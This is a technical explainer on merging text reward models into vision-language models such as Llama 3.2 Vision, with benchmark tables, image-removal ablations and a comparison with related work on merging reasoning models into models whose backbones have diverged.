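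Nearly all of the gain is in the hallucination category. The best merge with Tulu-2.5-RM ranked about 260 more pairs correctly than the reward model alone, and about 227 of them were hallucination pairs. With Tulu-3-RM, the TIES merge ranked about 281 more hallucination pairs and 25 more general pairs correctly, but 18 fewer reasoning pairs. The reasoning category has only 318 pairs, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. The general category has only 183, but the rise with Tulu-3-RM from 45.4% to more than 63% in three of the merges is large enough to take seriously.

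Captioning helped much less. It raised the accuracy of Tulu-2.5-RM by 4.9 points and that of Tulu-3-RM by 3.7 points, but left both below 50%. There are two likely reasons. The captions come from the same Llama model that does badly as a judge, so they can contain the same errors. The captioning model also writes its description without seeing the answers, so it may leave out the detail on which they disagree, whereas a merged model processes the answer and the image together.

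Li, Lin and colleagues also compare their merges with much larger systems. By macro average, DARE with task arithmetic and Tulu-3-RM reached 63.6%, against 53.9% for the 90-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, 62.4% for GPT-4o and 62.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These larger models date from 2024, and even for that year the result is less impressive than it looks, because the filtering puts generative judges such as GPT-4o and Gemini at a disadvantage against a scoring model with different tendencies. The Gemini models did far better on the random sample of pairs that Li, Wei and colleagues drew, but Li, Lin and colleagues did not test the merged models on such pairs.

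### How much the image contributes

One of the hallucination questions asks what is still on a tray. The correct answer is two portions of fries, and the wrong answer is two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM scored the correct answer 0.57 and the wrong one 1.21. That preference is sensible from the text alone, because the answer with the hot dogs is more complete.

All five merges with Tulu-2.5-RM reversed the order, scoring the correct answer (fries) above the hot-dog answer. Averaging scored them 0.61 and 0.38, task arithmetic 2.47 and 0.55, TIES 1.77 and 1.11, DARE with task arithmetic 2.59 and 0.63, and DARE with TIES 2.46 and 0.44. The hot-dog answer's score fell in every case, while the correct answer's score rose slightly with averaging and a great deal with the other methods.

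The researchers picked this example because it was a success. For a systematic test, they reran all the merged models without the image. Without an image, Llama 3.2's cross-attention layers have nothing to attend to, so the model is in effect the merged language backbone with the reward head on top. The table shows the overall accuracy without the image and the change in points when the image is included.

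| | Overall, no image | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tulu-2.5-RM**, averaging | 39.8 | −2.2 | +20.8 | −4.1 | +11.2 |
| task arithmetic | 44.9 | +4.3 | +20.4 | +0.6 | +13.0 |
| TIES | 42.7 | −1.1 | +23.0 | −0.6 | +13.5 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 44.5 | +4.4 | +23.4 | +2.2 | +15.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 45.6 | +3.3 | +19.2 | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| **Tulu-3-RM**, averaging | 51.0 | −1.1 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
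| task arithmetic | 50.5 | +3.8 | +19.3 | +4.4 | +13.2 |
| TIES | 46.8 | −0.6 | +33.5 | −3.2 | +19.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 53.3 | +3.8 | +18.4 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 49.0 | +8.7 | +20.9 | +1.9 | +14.2 |

Including the image raises scores on hallucination pairs by 18 to 34 points for the eight merges that use task vectors. This is strong evidence that image information reaches the reward head through a backbone that the image layers had never been paired with. The exception is the merge made by averaging with Tulu-3-RM, whose scores barely change when the image is removed.

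Part of the gain does not depend on the image. Tulu-3-RM alone scored 45.4% on the general pairs. After a merge by task arithmetic, it scored 59.6% without the image and 63.4% with it, so about 14 of the 18 points came from changing the language backbone. With Tulu-2.5-RM, task arithmetic raised the reasoning score from 54.1% to 59.1% without the image, and the image added only 0.6 points. Merging brings in the instruction tuning of Meta's chat model along with the image layers, and that tuning may improve the reward model's judgment of text. Alternatively, merging may just weaken a bias that the text reward model shared with the small judges. In either case, a developer could probably get this part of the gain by merging two text models.

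Taking the image away is also a rather blunt test, because it removes both the information in the picture and the signal that there is a picture at all. Li, Wei and colleagues labelled the errors in 895 of their pairs, and 531 were existence errors, in which an answer mentions an object that isn't there. If a merged model penalised extra objects whenever it received any image, it would reject the hot dogs and score well on the whole category without using what the picture shows. Running the merged models with the wrong picture would show whether this happens. A model that still preferred the fries when given a photograph of a harbour would not be using the content of the image. Li, Lin and colleagues don't report such a test, but one of their best-of-eight experiments partly makes up for it.

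### Choosing the best of eight answers

For best-of-N sampling, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model chose one. The questions came from two test sets, TextVQA and MMMU-Pro. TextVQA has 5,000 questions that require reading text in a photograph, such as a sign or a label, and the researchers asked for answers of a single word or phrase. MMMU-Pro has difficult questions from many academic subjects, and Llama wrote out its reasoning for these. Its standard version gives the question as text with ten options, and its vision version puts the question in the image, as a screenshot or photograph.

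The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was correct. For the merged models, the second number in each cell is the result without the image.

| | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro standard | MMMU-Pro vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's own ratings | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| **Tulu-2.5-RM** alone | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| with captions | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
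| merged, averaging | 54.7 / 45.8 | 27.8 / 29.1 | 22.1 / 21.6 |
| merged, task arithmetic | 59.0 / 38.7 | 31.0 / 31.8 | 22.7 / 21.0 |
| merged, TIES | 64.2 / 40.9 | 29.1 / 31.2 | 22.6 / 21.0 |
| merged, DARE with task arithmetic | 58.8 / 36.2 | 30.3 / 32.1 | 22.4 / 20.8 |
| merged, DARE with TIES | 57.3 / 36.9 | 31.6 / 32.1 | 22.0 / 20.8 |
| **Tulu-3-RM** alone | 27.4 | 29.4 | 20.4 |
| with captions | 38.3 | 31.3 | 23.7 |
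| merged, averaging | 45.8 / 20.3 | 29.1 / 28.6 | 19.0 / 20.3 |
| merged, task arithmetic | 36.0 / 34.8 | 31.6 / 31.7 | 20.9 / 20.6 |
| merged, TIES | 28.3 / 28.6 | 30.7 / 31.7 | 20.6 / 21.5 |
| merged, DARE with task arithmetic | 36.1 / 41.9 | 30.2 / 32.1 | 20.9 / 20.2 |
| merged, DARE with TIES | 56.9 / 27.7 | 31.4 / 30.8 | 21.8 / 20.4 |

The TextVQA results with Tulu-2.5-RM are the experiment's best evidence that merging works. The answers are so short that their wording gives little clue to which is right, and the questions were not chosen for being ones other judges got wrong. All five merges beat random choice, TIES by 16 points, and all five fell below it when the researchers removed the image. A general tendency to reject answers that mention extra objects could hardly produce this result. To pick the right word more often than chance, the merged model has to get some information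 about the text in the photograph.

With Tulu-3-RM, four of the five merges did worse than a random choice, and the TIES merge was 20 points below it. A reward model can only fall that far below chance if it consistently scores wrong answers above right ones. Li, Lin and colleagues attribute this to Tulu-3-RM, which was already poor at the task (27.4%), but they don't explain why it was. One possibility is that several of the eight candidates often agree on the right short answer, while another ignores the instruction and answers in a full sentence. A reward model that scores full sentences higher would then pick that one.

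The TIES merge with Tulu-3-RM shows the risk of choosing a merge by its score on one benchmark. Of the ten merges, it had the highest overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the largest benefit from the image on hallucination pairs, at 33.5 points. On TextVQA it had the lowest score of the ten, and the image made no difference. These results would fit a model that has come to penalize mentions of extra objects but cannot read the picture in detail, though a strong bias about the form of short answers could also hide real visual ability.

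On MMMU-Pro, the effects are all small. The best merges beat a random choice by 2.4 points on the standard version and 4.3 on the vision version, and they beat Llama's own ratings by about three points on each. Li, Wei and colleagues' benchmark used 1,568 single-image questions from MMMU-Pro. With that many questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the differences between merging rules mean little. Li, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a stronger judge, chose much better on questions of this kind.

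Captioning beat all ten merges on the vision version, scoring 23.4% and 23.7%, and roughly matched the best merges on the standard version. It probably did better than merging on the vision version because a caption of a screenshot can copy out the question, which gives the text reward model the kind of input it was trained for. Merging was much better where the answers differ in a visual detail, and captioning was slightly better where the image mainly contains text to reason about.

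Eight of the ten merges did slightly better on the standard version of MMMU-Pro without the image than with it. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that these answers depend more on reasoning than on sight, so a reward model can judge them by whether the argument is coherent. Results on the vision version support this explanation. In that version the question is in the image, so a merged model without the image has only the written answer, which may restate the question. The merged models still chose better than chance in every case. Most of their gains on MMMU-Pro may come from an ability that the text reward models already had.

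### Choosing the settings with 400 pairs

Li, Lin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the density by accuracy on 400 RLAIF-V pairs, and used another 100 to break ties. All 116 merges they tried scored between 46.5% and 58.0% on the 400 pairs.

| | Lowest | Highest | Chosen $\lambda$ | Chosen density | Overall on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tulu-2.5-RM**, averaging | 46.5 | 52.5 | 0.3 | | 51.0 |
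| task arithmetic | 49.3 | 55.3 | 1.0 | | 57.9 |
| TIES | 50.0 | 53.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 56.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 49.0 | 56.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 59.7 |
| DARE with TIES | 49.8 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 57.4 |
| **Tulu-3-RM**, averaging | 46.8 | 52.0 | 0.4 | | 51.5 |
| task arithmetic | 49.3 | 55.3 | 1.0 | | 63.7 |
| TIES | 51.0 | 54.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 50.0 | 58.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 65.4 |
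| DARE with TIES | 48.0 | 56.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 63.2 |

With a standard error of 2.5 points, the best of twelve settings would score about 54% on average even if all twelve produced independent random guesses. Several merging rules have best scores no higher than that, so the choice of setting for those rules was almost random.

A tie in the task arithmetic results with Tulu-2.5-RM illustrates the problem. Two settings reached the highest score of 55.3%: $\lambda = 1$, which adds both task vectors in full, and $\lambda = 0$, which adds neither. At $\lambda = 0$ the backbone is the ancestor, Llama-3.1-8B, with no preference training or instruction tuning. Li, Lin and colleagues used the extra 100 pairs to break the tie, and $\lambda = 1$ did better. If $\lambda = 0$ had done better, they would have selected a model whose backbone contained nothing from the text reward model.

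Single scores hide the effect of $\lambda$, but averaged over the four densities, accuracy on the 400 pairs was higher at $\lambda = 1$ than at $\lambda = 0.5$ for both DARE variants and both reward models. For DARE with task arithmetic, the means were 55.4% and 51.2% with Tulu-2.5-RM, and 56.0% and 50.7% with Tulu-3-RM. For DARE with TIES, the differences were 4.6 and 3.2 points, respectively. These results support adding the task vectors at full strength, but they can't distinguish one density from another.

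This pattern may also explain why averaging, which can never include both changes in full, did badly on the benchmarks. Some of the more elaborate rules' advantage may come from the larger scale rather than from how they resolve conflicts between weights. Plain task arithmetic at full scale, which does not resolve conflicts, scored within two points of the best rule on VL-RewardBench with Tulu-2.5-RM and within 2.3 points with Tulu-3-RM.

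Accuracy on VL-RewardBench depended little on the merge settings, so poorly chosen settings don't undermine the gains there. For DARE with task arithmetic and Tulu-2.5-RM, Li, Lin and colleagues found no significant effect of $\lambda$ on that benchmark, and merges that kept only 20% or 40% of each task vector still performed well. Settings mattered more on other tests. For the same merge, $\lambda = 1$ worked best on the standard version of MMMU-Pro. With averaging, a middle value of $\lambda$ worked best on VL-RewardBench, while a small value, which gives the reward model more weight, worked best on the vision version of MMMU-Pro. Settings chosen on one kind of preference pair may therefore be wrong for another.

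The low scores on RLAIF-V are puzzling. Excluding those merged by averaging, the merged models ranked at most 58% of RLAIF-V's ordinary pairs correctly, but between 58% and 74% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. Some of those hallucination pairs come from RLAIF-V, and one would expect lower scores on the benchmark because it selects harder pairs.

The labels are probably part of the explanation. RLAIF-V's developers made each pair by sampling several answers to the same question from a model, having an open vision-language model check each claim, and labeling the answer with the better total as preferred. They dropped pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. The two answers can therefore be similar, both can contain errors, and the AI checker can be mistaken. VL-RewardBench also draws on POVID, whose rejected answers contain deliberately inserted errors, and on human labels from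 RLHF-V. A good reward model would score higher on these pairs, especially after people had checked their labels.

The benchmark's choice of pairs could also have favoured the merged models. A model with the opposite bias to the small judges does well on the pairs they got wrong and badly on the pairs they got right, so its accuracy over all pairs is near 50%. If the small judges accept too many objects and a merged model accepts too few, the merged model will look much better on VL-RewardBench than it would in ordinary use. The TextVQA results make it unlikely that this fully explains the scores of the merges with Tulu-2.5-RM, but it remains a plausible explanation for most of those with Tulu-3-RM.

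Researchers could easily find out how much each explanation contributes. They could have people check the labels of the 400 pairs, or run a strong judge on them. If the judge also scored near 60%, that would suggest that the labels are bad. They could also run the merged models on the random sample of pairs that Li, Wei and colleagues used. Until someone does, the 66% on VL-RewardBench is not a good estimate of how often a merged model would rank two ordinary answers correctly.

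### What remains untested, and later merges

Li, Lin and colleagues tested merging with one vision-language model of 11 billion weights and two reward models of 8 billion each. They did not try other sizes, and they left out the Qwen family because they had no suitable Qwen-based reward model. Llama 3.2 is a favourable case for merging because its language backbone was frozen, so merging may not work as well with other models.

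The most important gap is that the experiment did not test the merged reward models in reinforcement learning. Training a language model against a reward model is a much harsher test than choosing among eight answers, because it pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. The failures on TextVQA are a mild form of this problem. A language model trained against the TIES merge with Tulu-3-RM could well become worse at giving short answers.

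As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment and no later merge of a text reward model into a vision-language model. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) cites the experiment as an example of merging across modalities, but uses merging to preserve a multimodal model's skill with plain text.

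The closest later evidence comes from merging other kinds of text model. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took language models specialized in Chinese and Japanese, mathematics, or instruction following and merged them into vision-language models with Mistral, Llama and Qwen2 backbones. They compared nine merging methods on six benchmarks.

Instruction following transferred best, with an average gain of 28.1 points. Idefics2-base, a vision-language model without instruction tuning, scored 9.8 on a test of instructions about images. Task arithmetic with the text model Mistral-7B-Instruct raised this to 75.9, compared with 56.4 for the official instruction-tuned version of Idefics2. Language skills improved by 3.4 points on average. Mathematical skills hardly transferred. The average gain on the mathematical part of MathVista, a test of visual mathematics,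 was about one point, and on another such test more than half of the merges lowered the score. Xu and colleagues found that merged models often improved slightly at reasoning but got worse at reading the picture.

These results fit the reward model experiment fairly well. A preference for helpful, well-organized answers is like instruction following because it applies to answers about images much as it does to other answers. Judging a solution to a problem with a diagram requires both sight and reasoning, and both studies found small gains on tasks that combine the two. The resemblance is only suggestive, since Xu and colleagues didn't merge any reward models. Their work does show that a text skill can be merged into vision-language models other than Llama 3.2.

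Xu and colleagues also chose their settings differently. They tuned on a random 20% of each benchmark and tested on the rest, so their settings suited the task. They gave the two models separate scales, whereas Li, Lin and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for both task vectors and so couldn't strengthen the reward model's contribution relative to the chat model's. Task arithmetic and DARE had the highest averages across all the tests, at 38.0 and 37.7. A method called NaN, which calculates the scales from the size of the models' weights and needs no tuning, averaged 37.1. A method of this kind would be worth trying for reward models, because the 400 validation pairs were so little help in choosing the settings.

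Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, are another obvious candidate for merging. Text versions have existed for longer than multimodal ones, and the MMMU-Pro results suggest that a reward model can judge much of a written solution without seeing the image, which is some reason to think merging could work. But the published multimodal process reward models were trained on multimodal data. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced a training set of about 400,000 examples, in which the model uses the image, the question and the previous steps to predict whether each step is correct. *ViLBench* (2025) describes a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, built by adding a linear scoring layer to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and training it on about 73,000 scored examples.

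Merging may also be less necessary here than it seems. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found that much of the usual training data is redundant. They matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset with a tenth of the data by favouring solutions that mix correct and incorrect steps and whose correct steps have reliable labels.

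## When the language backbones have diverged

Llama 3.2 and the two Tulu reward models are more closely related than most pairs of models. A developer who merges a different text reward model into a different vision-language model may find that the two language backbones diverged widely during training, started from different base models, or have weight matrices of different sizes.

### How backbones come to differ

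ToRA-Code-7B, a language model for mathematics, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, both descend from Llama-2-7B. ToRA-Code descends from it through Code Llama, which Meta trained further on a large amount of code, while LLaVA descends from it through the chat model Vicuna. When Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) merged the two by task arithmetic in *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, LLaVA's accuracy at reading text in photographs fell by half.

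Heavy training produces large task vectors, which are riskier to add than small ones. Task arithmetic ignores the interaction between the two vectors, which is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. If both vectors become ten times as large, their separate effects grow about tenfold and the interaction about a hundredfold. The two training runs may also have moved the same weight in opposite directions. If image training raised a weight by 0.3 and preference training lowered it by 0.3, the changes sum to zero and the merged model loses both.

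The problem is more basic when the two networks have different ancestors. Their units are in different orders, as in the fruit example, so weights in the same position have different functions. Task vectors don't help, because each one describes a change from a different starting point. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such pairs "hard to merge" in *AdaMMS* and don't try to merge them.

Merging software won't necessarily prevent this mistake. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have no common ancestor, but both have 32 layers and transformer matrices of the same sizes, so a program can average them without an error. *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a Llama 3 model among the math models merged into Idefics2, which has a Mistral backbone. The listing is probably a mistake, because the merged model's scores were unremarkable.

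Differences in size are easier to notice, because some weights in one model have no counterpart in the other to be added to. Qwen3-8B has 36 transformer layers, while Llama-3-8B has 32. Vocabularies differ too, and two tokenizers may split "mangosteen" into different pieces. A program could still match the tokens that both vocabularies contain, but if the models don't descend from the same base model, the numbers in the two embedding rows would have unrelated meanings.

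### Measuring the distance

For two models with a shared ancestor, a developer can calculate three simple measures before merging. One is the size of each task vector relative to the ancestor's weights, $\lVert\tau\rVert / \lVert\theta_A\rVert$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another is the cosine similarity of the two task vectors,

$$\cos(\tau_V,\tau_R)=\frac{\tau_V\cdot\tau_R}{\lVert\tau_V\rVert\,\lVert\tau_R\rVert},$$

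which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The last is the share of sign conflicts: among the weights that both models changed, the fraction that one raised and the other lowered. Two unrelated changes would have a cosine near zero and conflicts at about half of the positions.

The four-weight example used earlier to compare merging rules shows why more than one measure is useful. Its task vectors were (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2). The signs conflict at only one of the three weights that both models changed, yet the cosine is about −0.04 because that conflict involves one of the largest entries and cancels the agreement at the other two.

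The cosine must be computed between the task vectors, not the full backbones, because the ancestor's weights dominate the backbones and hide differences between the task vectors. Suppose the ancestor's weights have norm 100, and each task vector has norm 5 and is at right angles to them. The cosine between the full backbones is then 0.9975 if the task vectors are unrelated and 0.9950 if they are exactly opposed.

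In *DRIFT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared whole backbones layer by layer, using the size of the difference and the cosine similarity. They studied four pairs, each with a vision-language model and a text model trained for reasoning. The Llama and Mistral pairs were fairly close together. The Qwen pairs were much further apart, especially in the size of the difference, and Huang and colleagues think this explains why merging failed for the Qwen pairs.

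Hu and colleagues measured the size of each model's weight changes by their singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In the layers they examined, the mathematical model's changes had larger singular values than LLaVA's. They argue that the larger change overshadows the smaller one, and prove that if one change is at most a tenth the size of the other, the size of their sum is within 10% of the larger one's. The proof doesn't show that anything is lost, because the sum still contains the smaller change in full. Size does harm through the interaction between the changes, which the proof doesn't cover. Neither paper gives a value beyond which merging fails.

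### Why Llama 3.2 is an easy case

The vision-language task vector of a typical model has two parts, one from instruction tuning and one from training on images:

$$\tau_V = \tau_{\text{chat}} + \tau_{\text{image}}.$$

In Llama 3.2, $\tau_{\text{image}}$ is zero because Meta froze the backbone, so a developer can shrink $\tau_V$, trim it or drop it without removing anything the backbone learned from images.

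LLaVA's developers, by contrast, freeze the image encoder and train the connector and the language model on pairs of images and text, according to Hu and colleagues. The image vectors pass through the backbone, which has to learn to process them, so the model needs $\tau_{\text{image}}$ to process images. The Qwen vision-language models also have retrained backbones.

One of Hu and colleagues' results shows how much depends on $\tau_{\text{image}}$. They merged Qwen2-VL-7B with the text model Qwen2-Math-7B by task arithmetic and tried nine scales from 0.1 to 0.9. Even at 0.1, accuracy on MathVista fell from 55.4% to 25.8%. They appear to have applied the scale to both task vectors, as Li, Lin and colleagues did with Llama 3.2. If so, this merge contained very little of the mathematical model, and most of the damage came from removing nine tenths of the difference between Qwen2-VL's weights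 and its ancestor's.

### What happened when researchers merged reasoning models

The closest evidence on retrained backbones comes from studies of text models trained to reason, usually about mathematics. Researchers merged these models into vision-language models, hoping to improve answers to visual problems. None of the studies merged a reward model.

Chen and colleagues had moderate success with LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which has a Llama 3 backbone. They averaged it with Dart-Math, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematical problems, with LLaVA-NeXT's share set at 90%. On MathVista, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 28.9% on mathematical questions but fell from 51.7% to 48.7% on general ones. On MathVerse, which presents the same problems with varying amounts of text, the gain was 4.8 points when the text stated most of the problem and 1.4 points when the whole problem was in the image. Chen and colleagues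 chose the 90% share based on MathVista accuracy, so the MathVista gain may be slightly inflated.

Huang and colleagues used the same method on four pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after merging. The MathVerse column covers only problems presented entirely as images.

| Vision-language model | Text model | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (Llama 3) | Dart-Math | 37.4 → 38.2 | 13.8 → 15.8 | 16.0 → 17.4 |
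| Idefics2-8B (Mistral) | MetaMath | 51.8 → 53.2 | 17.1 → 11.8 | 11.0 → 12.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-Math | 61.2 → 60.2 | 21.1 → 21.7 | 26.9 → 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67.9 → 65.8 | 25.0 → 22.7 | 41.4 → 33.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that merging helps Llama and Mistral models and tends to harm Qwen models. The table supports this only weakly. The scores in its first two rows are identical to those Chen and colleagues already published, so they are not a replication. The changes for Qwen2-VL are too small to distinguish from chance, and one of the largest losses is in a Mistral model. Only Qwen2.5-VL got clearly worse. Huang and colleagues tried five merging methods on it, including TIES and two versions of DARE, and all five lowered its average over six scores, from 44.7 to between 40.3 and 42.8.

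The poor result may be due as much to the text model as to the Qwen family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B descends from Qwen2.5-7B through Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it was trained extensively on mathematics before it learned to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1. By contrast, Dart-Math and MetaMath are ordinary fine-tunes of general models.

Hu and colleagues report much worse failures. They merged LLaVA-1.5 with ToRA-Code, Qwen2-VL with Qwen2-Math, and InternVL3 (which has a Qwen2.5 backbone) with DeepSeek-R1-Distill. They propose IP-Merging, the last method in each group, as a remedy.

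| | MathVerse | MathVista | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**, unmerged | 11.3 | 25.2 | 47.5 |
| task arithmetic | 9.8 | 25.2 | 23.5 |
| TIES | 10.7 | 27.1 | 1.1 |
| IP-Merging | 15.3 | 28.2 | 47.6 |
| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, unmerged | 24.8 | 55.4 | 83.8 |
| task arithmetic | 9.3 | 31.1 | 37.9 |
| TIES | 5.3 | 29.3 | 3.1 |
| IP-Merging | 28.5 | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| **InternVL3-8B**, unmerged | 38.5 | 66.1 | 81.9 |
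| task arithmetic | 16.9 | 32.0 | 18.9 |
| TIES | 15.3 | 25.0 | 8.9 |
| IP-Merging | 39.0 | 67.6 | 82.3 |

Some of the lost accuracy could come from answer format, since a mathematical model may write out a calculation where TextVQA expects one word. But the MathVerse results show that merging also damaged the ability to interpret images. For LLaVA, task arithmetic left accuracy unchanged at 12.4% on problems stated mostly in text, but cut it from 9.1% to 0.9% on problems presented entirely as images.

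Huang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both merged Qwen2-VL with Qwen2-Math, but MathVista accuracy fell by 1 point in the first study and by 24 in the second. The difference is probably due to the merging recipe. Huang and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues, who always kept at least 80% of the vision-language model's weight changes, while Hu and colleagues scaled both models' changes equally. With both scaled by 0.9, the merged Qwen model scored 24.1% on MathVista and 0.0% on MathVerse. A similar setting worked best for the Llama 3.2 reward model, but a developer who copied it to a model with a retrained backbone might well destroy that model's ability to interpret images.

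A more recent experiment confirms that Qwen models can gain from merging if the text model's share is small. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained the text model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning and averaged its weights with those of Qwen3-VL-8B. MathVista accuracy was 75.0% before merging, 76.7% with a 5% share for the text model, 74.4% with 20% and 61.0% with 100%.

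### Why a reward model has less room

A 5% or 10% share for the reward model is probably too small. DogeRM, the text-only merge, recommends 50% to 80%, and Li, Lin and colleagues settled on 60% to 70% when they used averaging.

The last layer accounts for the difference between reasoning merges and reward merges. A reasoning merge keeps the vision-language model's word-prediction layer and leaves the backbone below it almost unchanged. A reward merge takes its last layer, the reward head, from the text reward model. If the backbone has been retrained, the merge needs enough of the vision-language model's weights to process images and enough of the reward model's weights for the reward head to work, and there may be no mixing ratio that satisfies both requirements.

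Merging a reward model could still be easier than these experiments suggest. Preference training is often short compared with the mathematical training behind Qwen2-Math, so a reward model's task vector may be much smaller. General preferences may also conflict less with image training than mathematics does. In Xu and colleagues' merges, instruction following seems to have conflicted less than mathematics did.

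The gains from reasoning merges may not carry over to scoring reward models either. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved most on the kinds of question where the merged model wrote longer answers. On geometry and algebra, its answers became more than two and a half times as long. A scoring reward model produces only a score, so it can't benefit from writing out longer reasoning. A generative reward model could, and it would also keep its word-prediction layer, so the reasoning experiments are a better guide to generative reward models.

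Damage is also harder to notice in a reward model, because a damaged one still gives every answer a plausible-looking score, while a vision-language model that can no longer read images gives obviously wrong answers. Anyone who merges a reward model into a retrained backbone should therefore check that the merged model's rankings change when the image does.

### Choosing which layers to merge

If perception and judgment depended on different layers, a developer could merge only the layers that matter for judgment. Chen and colleagues looked for such a division by replacing LLaVA-NeXT's layers one at a time with those of the original Llama. Replacing early layers hurt performance on general visual questions more than replacing late ones. They then restored LLaVA-NeXT's layers one at a time in the model merged with Dart-Math, and mathematical accuracy dropped noticeably from about the fifth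 layer onwards. They conclude that perception is mostly in the early layers and reasoning in the middle and late ones.

The division is less clean than this sounds. In an experiment that disabled whole layers by filling them with a constant, the early and middle layers mattered most for both kinds of question. Damage to an early layer spoils the input of every later one, so a large drop in performance doesn't prove that the disabled layer holds the ability being tested.

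Hu and colleagues chose layers by comparing the two task vectors. They merged a weight matrix only if the main directions of the two models' changes to it were similar enough. This selected less than 10% of the weights, mostly in layers 17 to 31. On MathVerse, LLaVA-1.5 scored 11.3% before merging, 9.8% with ordinary task arithmetic and 13.4% with task arithmetic on the selected layers. Of the five methods that Huang and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-VL, Layer Swap, which exchanges whole layers, had the lowest average.

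No study described here has tried choosing which layers of a reward model to merge. Keeping the early layers of the vision-language model is sensible, but the reward head may depend on changes throughout the backbone. A developer could test this without images by resetting a text reward model's layers to the ancestor's weights one at a time and counting how many text pairs it still ranks correctly. If only the late layers mattered, merging those alone would be promising.

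### Rescaling, projecting and masking

After selecting layers, IP-Merging rescales the text model's change in each selected matrix so that its singular values add up to the same total as those of the vision-language model's change. If the text model's total is 50 and the vision-language model's is 10, it multiplies the text model's change by 0.2. It then projects the result onto the directions in which the vision-language model changed during its own training, giving more weight to directions that the two models share. The printed formula for these weights would shrink the change to almost nothing, so the code presumably scales it differently.

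IP-Merging avoided the collapse of the simpler methods for all three models in the table, and TextVQA scores stayed within half a point of the originals. Mathematics scores rose by 3 to 5 points for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but by at most 1.5 for InternVL3, the strongest of the three. On MathVista, LLaVA scored 25.2% before merging, between 25.6% and 26.2% with any one of the method's three steps, and 28.2% with all three. With about a thousand questions, only the combined gain is clearly larger than noise.

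Hu and colleagues tested only mathematical models, and both rescaling and projection could cause trouble for a reward head. Suppose the text reward model scores a good answer 1.5 points above a bad one, and rescaling reduces this gap to 0.3. If the rest of the merge shifts the gap by −0.5, the bad answer ends up 0.2 points ahead. Without rescaling, the good answer would still lead by 1.0. Projection could remove preferences altogether. If a reward model learned to penalize rude answers through weight changes in directions that image training never used, projection would discard those changes.

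Researchers have tried TIES, which resolves sign conflicts, as a remedy on reward models. With Llama 3.2 it did no better overall than plain task arithmetic, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments it nearly eliminated the merged model's ability to read text in images. One reason may be that TIES trims small changes, many of which a retrained backbone may need. Hu and colleagues kept at most 30% of each task vector.

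Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modality Expansion and Retention for LLMs through Parameter Merging and Decoupling*, use masks to adapt merged weights to each type of input. They merged four models, for images, audio, video and three-dimensional point clouds. Although all four were fine-tuned from Vicuna, ordinary task arithmetic lowered average accuracy on seven image tasks from 62.2% to 54.9%. Their method computes a mask for each type of input, which keeps a merged weight change only if it has the same sign as the change in the original model for that input and is not much larger. Image tokens then pass through weights close to those of the original image model. With the masks, the models kept 99% of their original performance.

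A reward model could use the same idea, processing image tokens with the vision-language model's weights and text tokens with weights closer to the reward model's. The reward head reads the final hidden state, which belongs to a text token, so its input would come from weights more like those it was trained with. Li, Du and colleagues did not test this, and the text tokens would still have to take in information from image tokens processed with different weights.

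### Transferring only the last stage of training

Ji and colleagues take the difference between the two models apart before merging. Let $V$ be the vision-language model's backbone, $R$ the finished text model and $B$ the checkpoint from which the last stage of the text model's training started. Then

$$R - V = (B - V) + (R - B).$$

The first term on the right existed before that stage, so it is unrelated to what the stage taught. Averaging $V$ and $R$ mixes in both terms. A developer who wants only the new skill can add just $R-B$ to the vision-language model.

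This idea suits reward models well. Developers usually start preference training from an instruction-tuned model, so $R-B$ would contain the preference training and little else. Li, Lin and colleagues instead subtracted the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B, so their reward task vectors also contain any earlier instruction tuning. Subtracting the instruction-tuned checkpoint would give a smaller vector and perhaps less conflict. The developer only needs access to that checkpoint.

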